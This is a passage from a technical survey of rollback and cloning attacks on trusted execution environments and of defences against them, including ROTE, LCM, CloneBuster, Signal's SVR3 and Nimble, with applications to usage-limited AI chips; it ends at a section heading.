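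The release notes give no reason for the removal. The only explanation from Intel seems to be in a forum thread started by a developer, Jangid__Mohit_Kumar. An Intel customer support employee replied that servers were the biggest market for SGX and had no CSME, so Intel had decided to drop the service everywhere. The developer asked whether this was a market decision rather than a response to security problems, and the employee confirmed that it was a market decision. A support reply is weaker evidence than a statement from the people who made the decision, but this one is consistent with the release notes, which already listed the service as unsupported on Xeon E3 servers.

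The employee was probably wrong to say that Intel had dropped the service on every platform. According to Intel's support article, last reviewed in August 2021, the counter functions were still part of the SDK for Windows and worked on Windows 10.

### Intel's suggested replacements

According to Intel's support article, some cloud providers use a TPM for counters and a remote source for trusted time. The article's detailed instructions cover only time. They point developers to two TPM commands for reading the TPM's clock, which the enclave must call through the untrusted part of the application.

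An enclave would read a TPM's counter through the host, so the TPM would have to sign the reading together with a fresh nonce. The enclave would also need to know which TPM's signature to accept, because the host could otherwise pass the request to a second TPM.

The forum reply also repeats a suggestion that an enclave could get both time and a counter from a trusted time server. This does not work as described, because a restarted enclave cannot determine from the time alone which copy of its saved state is the latest. It needs a remote service that stores its latest version number, and ROTE builds such a service from a group of SGX machines.

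### The position in 2026

Intel has not restored the counters on Linux in any version after 2.7.100, according to the platform software's release notes of 30 April (Intel, 2026). On Windows, Intel expects to end service updates for both the SDK and the platform software by the end of the year, according to its release notes of 13 August (Intel, 2026).

Intel closed its EPID attestation service for SGX on 2 April 2025, according to its *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. Verifiers can no longer use the service to check the status of a Windows machine's platform services, even if the machine's counters still work.

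Newer TEEs have not replaced SGX's persistent counters. *TriHaRd* (2025) describes how Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect the time-stamp counter, a processor register whose value rises steadily while the machine runs. TDX detects the host's attempts to shift it, and SEV-SNP keeps it rising at a steady rate for each virtual machine. Despite its name, the register is a clock and not a persistent counter.

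Some smaller devices are better equipped to prevent rollback. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that OP-TEE, an open-source TEE, can use a protected area of flash memory to prevent software rollback. In the paper's own design, Keyfort, the firmware manages the counters, and each uses 24 bytes of memory.

Sommer and colleagues note that an earlier project used SGX counters for confidential virtual machines and had the same delays and the same wear within days. In their own system, CVM-Store, an outside party keeps the counters. It must also check which virtual machine is allowed to create a counter or resume from one; otherwise, an attacker could attach a valid counter to the wrong machine.

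## ROTE: counters kept by a group of machines

Intel's hardware counters were slow and wore out quickly. ROTE, the design by Matetic and colleagues, instead has several SGX machines keep counters for one another. When an enclave changes its state, it stores a counter value with enclaves on other machines. After a restart, it retrieves the value from them and compares it with the number in its sealed copy of the state.

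The other enclaves hold the value in their protected memory, which is fast and does not wear out. A restarted machine can recover its lost values from the others as long as enough of them are still running.

### Application enclaves and rollback enclaves

Each machine runs a rollback enclave, a system service that maintains counters for all the application enclaves on that machine. An application enclave communicates only with its local rollback enclave, through a small library. Each rollback enclave is helped by the rollback enclaves on the other machines, called its assisting enclaves, and assists them in turn.

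The rollback enclave keeps a table with one counter for each local application, and a counter of its own, which it raises whenever it raises one of the others. It sends only its own counter to the group, much as Intel's Platform Services Enclave sent the chipset a single hash.

### Updating the state

Suppose a rollback enclave's own counter stands at 7 when an application wants to save a new state. In the protocol that Matetic and colleagues describe, the update goes through these steps:

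1. The application enclave asks the rollback enclave to raise its counter.
2. The rollback enclave raises the application's counter in its table and raises its own counter to 8.
3. It signs the value 8 and sends it to the assisting enclaves.
4. Each assisting enclave writes 8 into its own table and returns an echo, a message confirming the value.
5. When enough echoes have arrived, the rollback enclave checks them and returns each one to its sender.
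6. Each assisting enclave checks the returned echo and, if it is still valid, sends a final acknowledgement.
7. When enough final acknowledgements have arrived, the rollback enclave accepts the new state and seals it.
8. It confirms the update to the application enclave, which accepts and seals its own new state.

In the first round, steps 3 and 4, the rollback enclave won't continue until enough machines have confirmed the new value, so the host can't quietly drop the messages. The signature prevents anyone else from forging a value.

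The application saves its state only after the group has the new number. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) points out that a crash between these two steps can leave the application stuck, as in the password module's lockout. In the Narrator system, the group stores a hash of the current state and the pending request so that the application can repeat the request, much as in Memoir.

### Why one round of echoes is not enough

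An assisting enclave can confirm a value and then lose it in a restart. *TEE Is Not a Healer* gives an example with three machines in which two confirmations are enough to complete an update. Applied to a counter, with machines M1, M2 and M3 assisting, it works out like this:

| Event | M1 | M2 | M3 | Echoes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| M3 receives 8 and sends an echo | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
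| Host restarts M3, which recovers its value from M1 and M2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| M2 receives 8 and sends an echo | 7 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

With a single round, the protected machine would now accept the update, although only M2 holds the new value. The host could then restart the protected machine and block its connection to M2. M1 and M3 would both return 7, and the protected machine would accept an old sealed copy marked 7. Every enclave would have followed the protocol, and the host would only have delayed some messages and restarted two machines. *TEE Is Not a Healer* reports a similar error in an earlier published design for TEEs.

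ROTE's second round detects the restart. M3 gets its echo back, but its table now contains 7, so it doesn't send a final acknowledgement. The protected machine has only M2's acknowledgement and cannot complete the update.

In the second round, the protected machine returns the echoes only after it has received enough of them, and a machine can confirm its echo only if it has kept the value since sending the echo. All the machines that send a final acknowledgement must therefore have held the new value at the same moment. If one of them restarts later, it can recover the value from the others.

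However, the same machines have to respond twice. If one of them fails between the rounds, the update may stall even if another machine is available to replace it. *TEE Is Not a Healer* therefore classes ROTE's counter protocol as safe but not guaranteed to make progress.

Its own design, TEE-Rex, gives each enclave a restart number that rises with every restart. When M3 restarts in the example, it sends its new restart number to M2 along with its request for the counter. M2 includes that number in its echo. The protected machine can then detect that M3 restarted after sending its echo, discard that echo, and wait for one from any other machine.

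### Recovering after a restart

When a rollback enclave restarts, it loses its own counter, the counters it held for other machines, and the session keys that protected its messages to them. It first establishes new session keys with the other rollback enclaves. It then requests its sealed state from the host and reads the counter value inside. The assisting enclaves send it the signed counter values they hold for it and for the rest of the group. If the highest value for its own counter matches the one in the sealed state, it accepts that state and resumes operation.

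When an application starts up or needs to check its state, it requests its counter from its local rollback enclave. The rollback enclave first checks with the group again that its own state is the latest, then returns the counter, which the application compares with the number in its sealed copy. Niu and colleagues explain that their similar design needs this extra query because the host may be running a second copy of the service on the same machine, and the copy that receives the request may be out of date.

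The new session keys are meant to cut off any older copy. Niu and colleagues found that a host could still use ROTE's restart protocol to run two groups in parallel, and then roll back or fork the applications that relied on them. In their corrected version, an enclave confirms with the rest of the group that it still belongs before it agrees on keys with a newcomer. This suggests that in ROTE, an enclave that the group had already replaced could still admit new members. The finding doesn't contradict the safety of the two-round update within a single group, but it means that the original ROTE protocols should not be used unchanged.

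### How many machines are needed

The group's size, n, depends on f, the number of compromised machines, and u, the number of machines that may be unreachable at any one time. On a compromised machine, the attacker has broken the SGX hardware and can make the enclave answer falsely. An update or a recovery needs answers from q of the n machines.

The group has to keep working when u machines are unreachable, so q can be at most n − u. The machines that answer during a recovery must also include at least one honest machine that took part in the last update. Two sets of q machines, chosen from n, share at least 2q − n members. Up to f of the shared machines may be compromised, so the overlap has to be at least f + 1:

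2q − n ≥ f + 1

Setting q to its maximum, n − u, turns this into n − 2u ≥ f + 1. The smallest group that works is therefore

n = f + 2u + 1, with q = f + u + 1.

With one compromised and one unreachable machine, n is 4 and q is 3, and any two sets of three share at least two machines. In the following case, M3 is compromised and a different machine is unreachable each time:

| Machine | Update from 7 to 8 | Later recovery |
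|---|---|---|
| M1 | Confirms 8 | Unreachable |
| M2 | Confirms 8 | Returns 8 |
| M3 (compromised) | Confirms 8 | Returns 7 |
| M4 | Unreachable | Returns 7 |

Two of the three answers are 7, but the protected machine takes the highest signed value, so it rejects a sealed copy marked 7. M3 can return an old value but not 9, because the protected machine has never signed that number.

Adding a machine without raising q would weaken the group. With five machines and three answers, the two sets might share only M3, and the protected machine could receive 7 in all three answers, so a group of five would need four answers.

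Matetic and colleagues' diagram for the formula shows the protected machine separately from the n machines. The formula therefore seems to count only the assisting machines, so the example would need five computers in total. Narrator instead includes the requesting enclave in its group of 2f + 1, where f is the number of machines that have crashed or not yet recovered.

A compromised machine can also withhold its answer, which ROTE's formula doesn't automatically allow for. With f = 2 and u = 1, the group has five machines and needs four answers. If both compromised machines stay silent, only three can answer and the group stops. Applications still won't accept an old state, but they can't save a new one. According to the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, ROTE needs u = f, and hence n = 3f + 1, to be safe and to keep running when the compromised machines go silent.

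The same post proves that TEEs without persistent storage need at least 3f + 1 machines to solve the general problem of reaching agreement when messages may be badly delayed. With three machines, an attacker who controls the middle one can have it agree on one value with the first machine, restart it from its initial state, and have it agree on a different value with the third, even though the middle machine runs the correct program throughout.

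### Setting up the group

Attestation can prove that each member is a genuine rollback enclave on genuine hardware, but not that there is only one group. If a host could set up two groups, an application might store its latest state with one and later recover an old state using the other.

ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to set up the group. Niu and colleagues object that this puts trust back in a single party. Their system, Narrator, replaces the administrator with a public blockchain, on which each machine registers once. If a second rollback service starts on the same machine, it finds the earlier entry and stops. A crash during registration permanently excludes that enclave, because nobody can distinguish the crash from an attempt to create a second group. The Narrator prototype does not implement the blockchain step.

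The group's membership also has to change as machines fail or wear out. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a system for processing private data in TEEs, notes that ROTE has no mechanism for changing the group and calls such a mechanism critical for production systems. An administrator who replaces machines one after another would have to be trusted as much as one who sets up the group.

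### All or nothing

Matetic and colleagues state ROTE's guarantee as follows: the only way to violate integrity is to reset all participating machines to their initial state. They call this all-or-nothing rollback. A host that wants to undo one payment can't restore yesterday's balance for that account alone. It has to erase the counters of every application on every machine in the group. (The parallel groups that Niu and colleagues found are an exception, so the guarantee depends on their correction or something equivalent.)

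A reset of this kind would be hard to carry out in secret if several organisations each owned a few of the machines, because every organisation would have to lose its counters at the same time and would notice the loss.

Unlike ROTE, a hardware counter survives a power cut on its own. Gregor and colleagues describe ROTE's protection as less robust than Intel's platform counters because ROTE keeps its values in the memory of a group of machines. If too many machines lose power together, their sealed copies are still on disk, but the remaining machines can't supply enough answers to show which copies are the latest. The group then has to stop until someone re-establishes it.

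### Speed

On a local network, ROTE added only 1 to 2 milliseconds to a state update, compared with 80 to 250 milliseconds for an Intel hardware counter. Matetic and colleagues tested three kinds of group:

| Group | Machines | Range of plotted times |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | 2 to 4 | About 1.0 to 2.6 ms |
| Local network, simulated | 2 to 20 | About 0.6 to 3.2 ms |
| Geographically distributed | 2 to 6 | About 200 to 1,400 ms |

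The tests on real local hardware used at most four machines, and the figures for larger groups come from simulation. The distributed groups were no longer faster than Intel's counters, but they still had no flash memory to wear out. *CRISP* lists ROTE's lifetime as unlimited, but it describes the complexity of such systems as an obstacle to wide adoption.

A busy service may get fewer updates than these delays suggest. Niu and colleagues measured about 6,000 updates a second for Narrator with five machines and reported that this was 30 times ROTE's throughput. That implies about 200 updates a second for ROTE, but delays of 1 to 2 milliseconds would allow 500 to 1,000 a second, even with updates made one after another. The difference may be due to the time an application needs to save its own state, which Niu and colleagues included in their comparison.

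Updates take longer when the machines are farther apart, because each update needs two round trips. Niu and colleagues simulated a network with a 20-millisecond round trip, and Narrator's basic two-round updates took about 44 to 51 milliseconds. Reads need only one round trip and took about 21 to 26 milliseconds. This delay would hardly affect a governed chip that updated its usage record once a minute.

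### When one operator owns every machine

The formula assumes that no more than u machines are unreachable at once. This is reasonable if machines fail independently, but an operator who owns the whole group can erase all the counters by switching off every machine together, without attacking the hardware.

If the operator is also the administrator, it can restart the machines, create a new group whose counters start over, and withhold all the old sealed copies. A program that enforces a limit of 1,000 uses would then regain its full allowance, and ROTE's guarantee does not cover this reset.

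An ordinary power failure in a single data centre would have the same first effect. A remote verifier might learn that the group had stopped and a new one had replaced it, but could not tell from this whether the operator had erased the counters deliberately.

Placing some of the machines with another party helps only if the operator can't complete an update without them. In the group of four assisting machines that needs three answers, if the other party runs just one, the operator's three can complete every update alone. The operator can keep the outside machine out of date by blocking its connection, then erase the other three.

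With two outside machines, the operator has only two of its own, so every update must reach at least one machine the operator can't switch off. In general, the other party needs to run u + 1 machines. If the operator then erases its own counters, the group stops, but an outside machine still holds the latest value. The other party also needs a veto over new groups, since the operator could otherwise form one from only its own machines. A verifier would have to check which group a report relied on.

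This arrangement still assumes that at most f machines are compromised. An operator with physical access to several identical machines may be able to break all of them in the same way. To allow for that, f has to equal the number of machines the operator contributes. The formula then requires 2u + 1 outside machines, however many the operator adds. But 2u + 1 honest machines already form a complete group on their own, so the operator's machines contribute nothing to the protection against rollback. For a governed chip whose owner is the suspected attacker, it would be simpler to keep the counter entirely on machines that the owner doesn't control. (None of this helps if the owner has broken the governed chip itself, because the chip could then sign false reports.)

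Outside machines also give the other party power over the chip. If the chip can't record its use without these machines, the other party can stop the chip by switching them off, and a network failure can stop it too. The chip could be allowed to run for a limited time without contact, but its owner could then erase anything recorded since the last update that reached the outside machines.

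## Cloned enclaves and forked histories

A chip's owner can't turn back a counter that someone else keeps. But the counter doesn't show how many copies of an enclave are running, so the host can still clone the enclave.

### Why clones look the same

SGX prevents some kinds of copying. Briongos and colleagues explain that the host can't duplicate a running enclave together with its memory, because the processor encrypts that memory and tracks which enclave owns each page. Sealing also ties the enclave's data to one machine. But the host can start the same program again on that machine, as often as the machine's resources allow.

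All these instances have the same identity, so the processor derives the same sealing key for each of them. If a customer attests one instance and gives it a secret, which it then seals to disk, all the others can open the file. Intel acknowledges that SGX has no way to distinguish them. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because it proves only that some instance of the right program has just answered, and a different instance may have answered the previous time.

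*No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) points out that clones of an enclave that uses a counter must run at overlapping times to fork its history. If the host starts the second instance after the first has saved its state, the second has to load that state and continue from it, so there is only one history. The history forks if both instances start from the same state before either has saved a new one.

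Two instances can even get the same number from a counter that works perfectly. BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data, was open to rollback, and other researchers had proposed using a monotonic counter to number its stored items. In the repaired version, the enclave raises the counter and then reads it in a separate step. If the counter stands at 5 and two instances both raise it before either reads it, both will read 7. Each then seals a different item as number 7, and no item gets number 6. Briongos and Soriente carried out this attack, and BI-SGX's developers agreed to take cloning into account in later releases. A verifier reading those numbers would see a duplicate and a missing value, although the counter had gone from 5 to 6 to 7 and never fallen. (An increment command that returned its own result would have given the instances 6 and 7.)

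### What cloning can break

Briongos and colleagues divide cloning attacks into three classes. The first affects databases that keep their integrity records only in protected memory. Suppose two offices share a set of customer records, and the host connects each office to a separate instance of the database. Each office verifies through attestation that its enclave is genuine and gets confirmation of every change it makes, but neither sees the other's changes.

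The second class affects programs that seal their state so they can resume after a restart. Clones of such a program can produce several valid sealed states, and the host can choose which one to supply. The host can also move a customer from one instance to another, and the customer will assume that the enclave has crashed and restarted. The customer may then receive an old value, as in a rollback, even though the program is protected against ordinary rollback. Similarly, if a program enforces a usage limit, two instances that each start with 100 permitted uses could allow 200 in total, unless every use also went through a shared counter.

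Attacks in the third class target users of a proxy that mixes many people's requests so that nobody can link a request to a person. The host splits the users into smaller groups, each with its own instance of the proxy, which leaves fewer possible senders for each request. With one user per instance, the host can identify every sender. The users still get correct answers, so they have no reason to suspect anything.

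### The study of 72 applications

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found that 14 (about 19%) were vulnerable to cloning. Seven never sealed any state, so they had nothing to roll back. Four sealed their state but had no protection against rollback. The other three, including BI-SGX, were vulnerable even though they used a monotonic counter.

Databases and similar stores did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable. None of the seven machine-learning applications was vulnerable. Eleven of the 72 applications relied on a trusted third party, usually a public ledger, to prevent forking. One application, Proof of Luck, blocked clones by reserving every monotonic counter on the machine when it started, which left none for other programs.

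The 72 applications came from two curated lists of SGX projects. Briongos and colleagues left out libraries and frameworks, which are not complete enclaves that a host could clone. They also left out the 55 of 148 projects in the relevant categories that had no proper design documents. For the rest, they started from the published description of each design. Source code was often of limited use because 42 of the 72 had no complete open-source version. They counted an application as vulnerable only if cloning led to a meaningful exploit, and they did not count denial of service.

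The result is therefore mostly a judgement about designs. Briongos and Soriente report building a working attack only against BI-SGX. The count comes from their 2023 paper, and the 2026 paper adds the detailed classification. Many of the projects are research prototypes, so the 19% is not an estimate of the share of commercial SGX systems that are vulnerable. The result also shows that designers who had considered rollback could still overlook cloning.

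Later work suggests this has continued. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 29 proposals for blockchains that use TEEs and found cloning flaws in three production platforms. *ODYSSEY* (2026), a design for confidential blockchains, describes cloning but leaves the defence to future work.

### Two verifiers and two perfect sequences

Suppose an enclave keeps the usage record of a governed chip and stops the chip after 100 hours. It checks a monotonic counter when it starts, then numbers its reports in memory. Two verifiers, A and B, are each supposed to receive every report. The host starts two instances from the same sealed state and connects one to each verifier:

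| Report number | Verifier A receives | Verifier B receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job P, 30 hours | Job S, 25 hours |
| 2 | Job Q, 20 hours | Job T, 35 hours |
| 3 | Job R, 40 hours | Job U, 30 hours |

Each verifier sees the sequence 1, 2, 3, with valid signatures, fresh nonces and the correct code hash. Neither sees a regression, duplicate, jump or gap. Each also sees a total of 90 hours, which is under the limit, but the chip has run for 180 hours.

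The verifiers can discover this only by comparing the contents of the reports they received, or hashes of the contents. They will then find two different reports with the number 1. Comparing their latest report numbers is not enough, because both are 3, and in this case the totals match too. More generally, Brandenburger and colleagues say that when messages can be delayed indefinitely, clients can't detect a fork unless they communicate with each other directly.

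If each report had to carry a new value of the hardware counter, both instances would take values from the same series, and each verifier would probably see gaps. Comparing the verifiers' lists also fails if the second instance sends its reports to nobody, because verifier A would still receive a sequence without gaps and there would be no second list to compare it with.

### Lightweight Collective Memory

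Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), the protocol that Brandenburger and colleagues published in 2017, has the clients of an enclave remember a little of its history. Each client stores the sequence number of its own last operation and a hash that covers every operation up to that point. The enclave keeps a matching record for every client. Suppose Alice's last operation was number 7, with the hash H₇, and Bob has since carried out number 8. Alice's next operation goes as follows:

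1. Alice sends her request together with 7 and H₇, encrypted with a key that the clients share with the enclave.
2. The enclave looks up its own record of Alice's last operation. If the record does not contain 7 and H₇, it halts.
3. It numbers the request 9, carries it out, and extends the hash chain: H₉ = Hash(H₈ ‖ request ‖ 9 ‖ Alice).
4. It updates its record for Alice, encrypts its state, and gives the encrypted copy to the host for storage.
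5. It returns the result with 9 and H₉. It also returns H₇, so that Alice can match the reply to her request.
6. Alice checks H₇ and stores 9 and H₉ in its place.

If the host now restores a state from before operation 7, the enclave's record for Alice will be out of date, and the enclave will halt at her next request. Restoring a state saved between operations 7 and 8 is harder to detect. If Alice has not yet made her new request, that request will pass the check, and she will continue without knowing that Bob's operation has disappeared. Bob's next request will carry 8 and H₈, which the enclave will not recognise. The host can avoid detection only by never letting Bob reach that instance again.

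This guarantee is called fork-linearizability. Under ordinary linearizability, all operations appear to happen in a single sequence that agrees with real time. Fork-linearizability allows the history to split into branches, but each client sees a correct history along its own branch. If two clients have both seen an operation, they have seen the same history before it, so the host can't rejoin two branches unnoticed. According to Brandenburger and colleagues, no stronger consistency is possible if the clients don't communicate with each other and the enclave has no trusted memory that survives a restart.

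LCM also gives clients a sign of a possible fork. Each reply contains the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients are known to have seen. If the host separates two clients from a group of five, that number stops rising for those two, but the other three still form a majority and may notice nothing. With only two clients, a majority means both, so the number would stop for each. If the two verifiers had used LCM, the number would have stayed at zero while their reports went from 1 to 3. The number also stops when the other clients are idle, so Brandenburger and colleagues suggest that clients send dummy operations at regular intervals.

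Brandenburger and colleagues tested LCM on a small database with up to 32 clients. With LCM, the database had 0.72 to 0.98 times the throughput it had in SGX without rollback protection when the enclave handled requests in batches, and 0.67 to 0.95 times without batching. Running the database in SGX without rollback protection gave 0.42 to 0.78 times its throughput outside SGX. A version that imitated an Intel counter completed only about 12 operations a second.

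In these tests, the programs did not wait for each write to reach the disk, but they must wait to survive a crash. With the wait, LCM with batching ran at 0.71 to 0.75 times the speed of the comparable SGX database. A crash then does not cause a lockout, because the client resends its request with a retry mark and the enclave either carries it out or returns the saved result.

LCM assumes that all clients are honest and trust one another. That assumption may suit employees of one company, but verifiers from rival governments might not accept it, particularly since all clients hold the same communication key.

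Wilde and colleagues raise a different objection, about programs that use random numbers. The host can send one request to several clones, each of which draws its own random numbers, and then forward the reply it prefers. LCM's hash covers the request, its number and the client, but not the result, so all the clones compute the same hash. The host can then discard the other clones without leaving two branches for anyone to find.

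### CloneBuster: looking for a twin in the cache

In CloneBuster, a system that Briongos and Soriente describe, an enclave looks for its own clones through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the machine share. The system doesn't need a trusted third party or clients that keep state.

Instances of the same program always use the same group of places in the cache, called sets. On the test machine, each set had room for 16 blocks of data. An enclave fills 12 of the 16 and then repeatedly times how long its data takes to read. If a second instance is running, the two need room for 24 blocks, so each pushes out some of the other's data, which takes noticeably longer to read back from main memory. A simple threshold on the number of slow reads detected clones about as well as more elaborate classifiers.

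Briongos and Soriente measured accuracy with the F1 score, which reflects both missed clones and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When it based each decision on 1,024 measurements, CloneBuster scored 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 beside a video encoder that used the cache heavily. With a single measurement per decision, it scored about 0.91 in both cases. CloneBuster slowed a set of cryptographic programs by about 5% and BI-SGX by about 4%.

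In the BI-SGX tests, the false-alarm rate was 0.15%. A check of 256 measurements takes only about 31 microseconds on this processor, so an enclave that checked continuously would raise nearly 50 false alarms a second. CloneBuster is therefore more practical when it checks only during short critical steps, such as the moment between raising a counter and sealing the new state.

The host can also trigger an alarm by filling the same part of the cache. This stops the enclave but doesn't fork it. Slowing the thread that CloneBuster uses as a clock is more dangerous, because slow reads may then look fast. The 2023 version did not handle this attack, although Briongos and Soriente believe an extra check could. They leave open whether a host could avoid detection by interrupting the instances at well-chosen moments.

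CloneBuster detects clones only on the machine where it runs. This is enough for sealed state, which no other machine can open, but a host could presumably run copies of an in-memory database on two machines, and neither copy would detect the other. The enclave also needs to know the processor's exact cache layout. Briongos and Soriente assume that a cloud provider would report this honestly to protect its reputation, and they say CloneBuster is not designed to counter a malicious provider. The owner of a governed chip may have much more to gain from lying than a cloud provider does.

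### Pallas and Aegis: one admitted instance per machine

Another approach is to let clones start but ensure that other machines accept messages from only one of them. *Pallas and Aegis*, by Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, applies this to consensus protocols, in which machines called replicas vote on a single order of transactions. If a replica could clone its TEE, it could vote for two conflicting orders. Pallas is the voting protocol, and Aegis keeps the replicas synchronized and controls which TEEs may vote.

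Whenever a TEE starts, it generates a new nonce and keeps it only in volatile memory. It sends the other replicas a signed request to join, containing the nonce and a session number. The replicas vote on this request as they would on any transaction, and accept at most one nonce per replica for each session. At the end of the current session, Aegis admits the TEEs with accepted nonces.

A clone has a different nonce, so it can't vote. A restarted TEE has lost its nonce, so it must apply again and wait until the next session, whatever sealed state the host supplies. This wait prevents the old and new instances of a replica from both voting in the same session.

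The system needs 2F + 1 replicas, where F is the number of malicious replicas plus the number whose TEEs have crashed. In a test across four European regions, a similar protocol that saved its counters through ROTE had 41% lower throughput than Pallas. But restarts reduced Pallas's throughput by up to 13% when three of seven replicas rejoined in every session, and by up to 69% when 20 of 41 did. Decouchant and colleagues calculate that a restarted TEE might have to wait 13 to 40 seconds to rejoin the larger group, compared with about 0.13 seconds for the smaller one.

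A verifier of governed chips could use the same idea by registering one nonce per chip for each reporting period and rejecting reports with any other nonce. It would need to identify each chip, since two instances could otherwise register as two chips. Two verifiers could also detect the fork in the earlier example from one report each, because the two instances would have different nonces.

In a consensus protocol, a clone is harmless once the other replicas ignore its votes. But an AI chip does useful work whether or not anyone accepts its reports, so a rejected clone could keep training a model. Preventing this would require a chip that cannot continue without input from the verifier.

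## Rollback protection in cloud services

Cloud services that run in TEEs must guard against both old state and clones, but the server processors they run on have no persistent counter. Their machines also fail, and operators routinely replace them. Like ROTE, the designs that operators and researchers have built keep a record of the latest state on more than one machine. They can also replace a failed machine, and some can restore lost data.

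### Detecting a rollback and recovering from one

Chu and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A program is *rollback-detecting* if it detects a rollback attack and halts. It is *rollback-resistant* if, after an attack, it always returns to a state it could have reached after an ordinary crash and continues from there.

With only a counter, a service can detect a rollback but can't recover from it, because the counter doesn't store the missing data. Recovery requires a second copy of that data on a machine that the attacker hasn't rolled back.

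Detecting a rollback is often not enough for a service with many users. An attacker who restarted a server with an old disk could halt the service for everyone, and a failed disk could do the same by accident. The operator can't simply load last night's backup, because the backup is also an old copy. If the service limits password guesses, restoring the backup would make every guess used since then available again.

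### SVR3: guess counts that never reach a disk

Signal is a messaging app with tens of millions of users, and the company doesn't hold the keys to their encrypted data. A user who loses a phone can recover a key with a PIN. Because PINs are short, the service has to limit guesses, and that limit must also apply to Signal's own staff and its cloud providers. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang et al., 2024) describes Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), which Signal was rolling out at the time.

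SVR3 keeps guess counts and secrets in enclave memory and never seals them, so the disk holds no old copy for a host to restore. But a server that reboots loses everything it held. Even to install some security updates, operators have to start a new server, let it copy the data from a peer running the same code, and then switch off the old one.

Each cluster has seven servers, which keep identical data using a modified version of Raft, a common replication protocol. In ordinary Raft, the servers elect a leader. The leader gives each request a position in a log, sends it to the other servers (its followers), and treats it as final once a majority has stored it.

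Raft tolerates servers that crash, but not a server that returns to an earlier state. Someone with physical access to a server could cause such a rollback by replacing pages of the enclave's encrypted memory with older copies. If the leader stored a guess at position 8 in its log and then lost it in a rollback, it would store the next guess at position 8 too. The followers would accept the new guess because they check its position and the leader's term, but not its contents. The attacker could repeat this without limit.

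Signal's version gives each log entry a hash of its contents and the previous entry's hash. A follower rejects an entry that doesn't fit its own chain, so the leader can't reuse position 8. An attacker who can roll back one server could still trigger an election among servers that never received the first guess.

A larger quorum prevents this. If an attacker can roll back up to s of the m servers, the number that must agree is

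⌊(m + s) / 2⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In production, m is 7 and s is 2, so five servers must agree. Any two groups of five share at least three servers, and at least one of those three still has its latest memory. In return, the cluster can keep working with only two servers down, compared with three in ordinary Raft.

SVR3 also adds a second round of messages, as ROTE does. In ordinary Raft, a new leader can make followers delete an entry that isn't final yet. In SVR3, once five servers have stored a guess, the leader has them promise never to delete it. The guess becomes final when five have promised, and the cluster answers the user only after that.

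An attacker might instead roll back just the memory page that holds one user's guess count. To catch this, each enclave keeps a hash tree over its user records and log, and checks both against the same top hash before it processes a guess.

Connell and colleagues prove that no server will apply two different entries at the same position, as long as the attacker rolls back no more than s servers. They don't try to keep a cluster running during a physical attack.

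### Splitting the secret between vendors

Signal's design has one cluster on Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, one on AMD SEV-SNP in Google's, and one on Nitro, Amazon's own TEE. When a user enters a PIN, the phone sends a disguised form of it to all three. Each cluster combines this with a secret key it holds for that user and returns the result, without learning the PIN or whether it was correct. The phone needs all three results to recover the user's secret.

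A cluster deletes its key for the user after a fixed number of answers, u, unless the user's phone renews the allowance. Together, n clusters can give nu answers, so if each guess uses t + 1 answers, an attacker gets at most nu/(t + 1) guesses, rounded down. In Signal's design, n is 3 and t is 2, so the limit is u. This limit holds even if the attacker has taken over two clusters and removed their limits, because every guess still needs an answer from the third. An attacker who took over all three could test PINs offline without limit.

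Recovery also stops working if any one of the clusters is down. If a cluster permanently loses its data, most users lose nothing, because their phones still hold the secret and can create a new backup. Only users who lose their phones before creating the new backup are at risk.

In tests, storing a key took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering one took almost the same time. The servers cost $0.0025 per user per year. These figures come from a staging system for 10 million users, with five servers per cluster and s set to 1, so the production system may differ.

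### Nimble: a ledger of digests

SVR3 can keep its whole database in memory because each user takes up only about 185 bytes per server, but many services store far more. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) lets an application keep its data in ordinary cloud storage and protect only a digest, a hash of the current state.

In their system, small trusted programs called endorsers run in TEEs on different machines. Each application has a ledger, and an endorser remembers only the ledger's latest entry and its position. An untrusted coordinator passes messages to the endorsers and keeps the full ledger in ordinary storage. If the latest entry is number 7, an update works as follows:

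1. The application writes its new state to storage, signed and marked 8.
2. It asks Nimble to append the digest of that state at position 8.
3. The coordinator stores the entry and forwards it to the endorsers.
4. Each endorser checks that its latest position is 7, replaces the entry, and signs the new entry and position.
5. The coordinator returns a receipt with signatures from a majority of endorsers, and the application checks it.

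To read, the application sends a nonce. Each endorser signs the nonce together with its latest entry and position. The application accepts the answer if a majority signed the same entry, then compares the digest with a hash of the data it got from storage. An old receipt fails because it has the wrong nonce, and old data fails because its hash doesn't match. Any two majorities share at least one endorser, and endorsers have no command to move a ledger backwards.

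If the application crashes between steps 1 and 2, storage is at 8 and the ledger is at 7. After a restart, the application finds its own signed state marked 8 and completes the append. Sending the request twice is safe because only one entry can take position 8. For the same reason, two clones of the application can't both append at that position.

### Replacing Nimble's endorsers

An endorser that crashes loses its memory and can't rejoin. The coordinator therefore has to bring in new endorsers before too many fail, and it does so in three phases:

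1. *Finalise*: each old endorser signs its final state and the list of new endorsers, then erases its signing key. The coordinator collects these statements from a majority.
2. *Initialise*: the coordinator gives the new endorsers the state of all ledgers, and each signs what it received.
3. *Activate*: a new endorser starts work only after checking that a majority of the old group has finalised and that a majority of the new group holds the same state. It also checks that this state includes the latest entries reported by the old group.

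After the first phase, the old group can't produce another receipt, because a majority of its endorsers have no keys. It can't have two successors either, since each old endorser signs only one list of new members and any two majorities overlap. This rules out the parallel groups that a host could create with ROTE's restart protocol.

Nimble handles no requests during the change. Angel and colleagues measured a median pause of 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million.

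### What Nimble tolerates and costs

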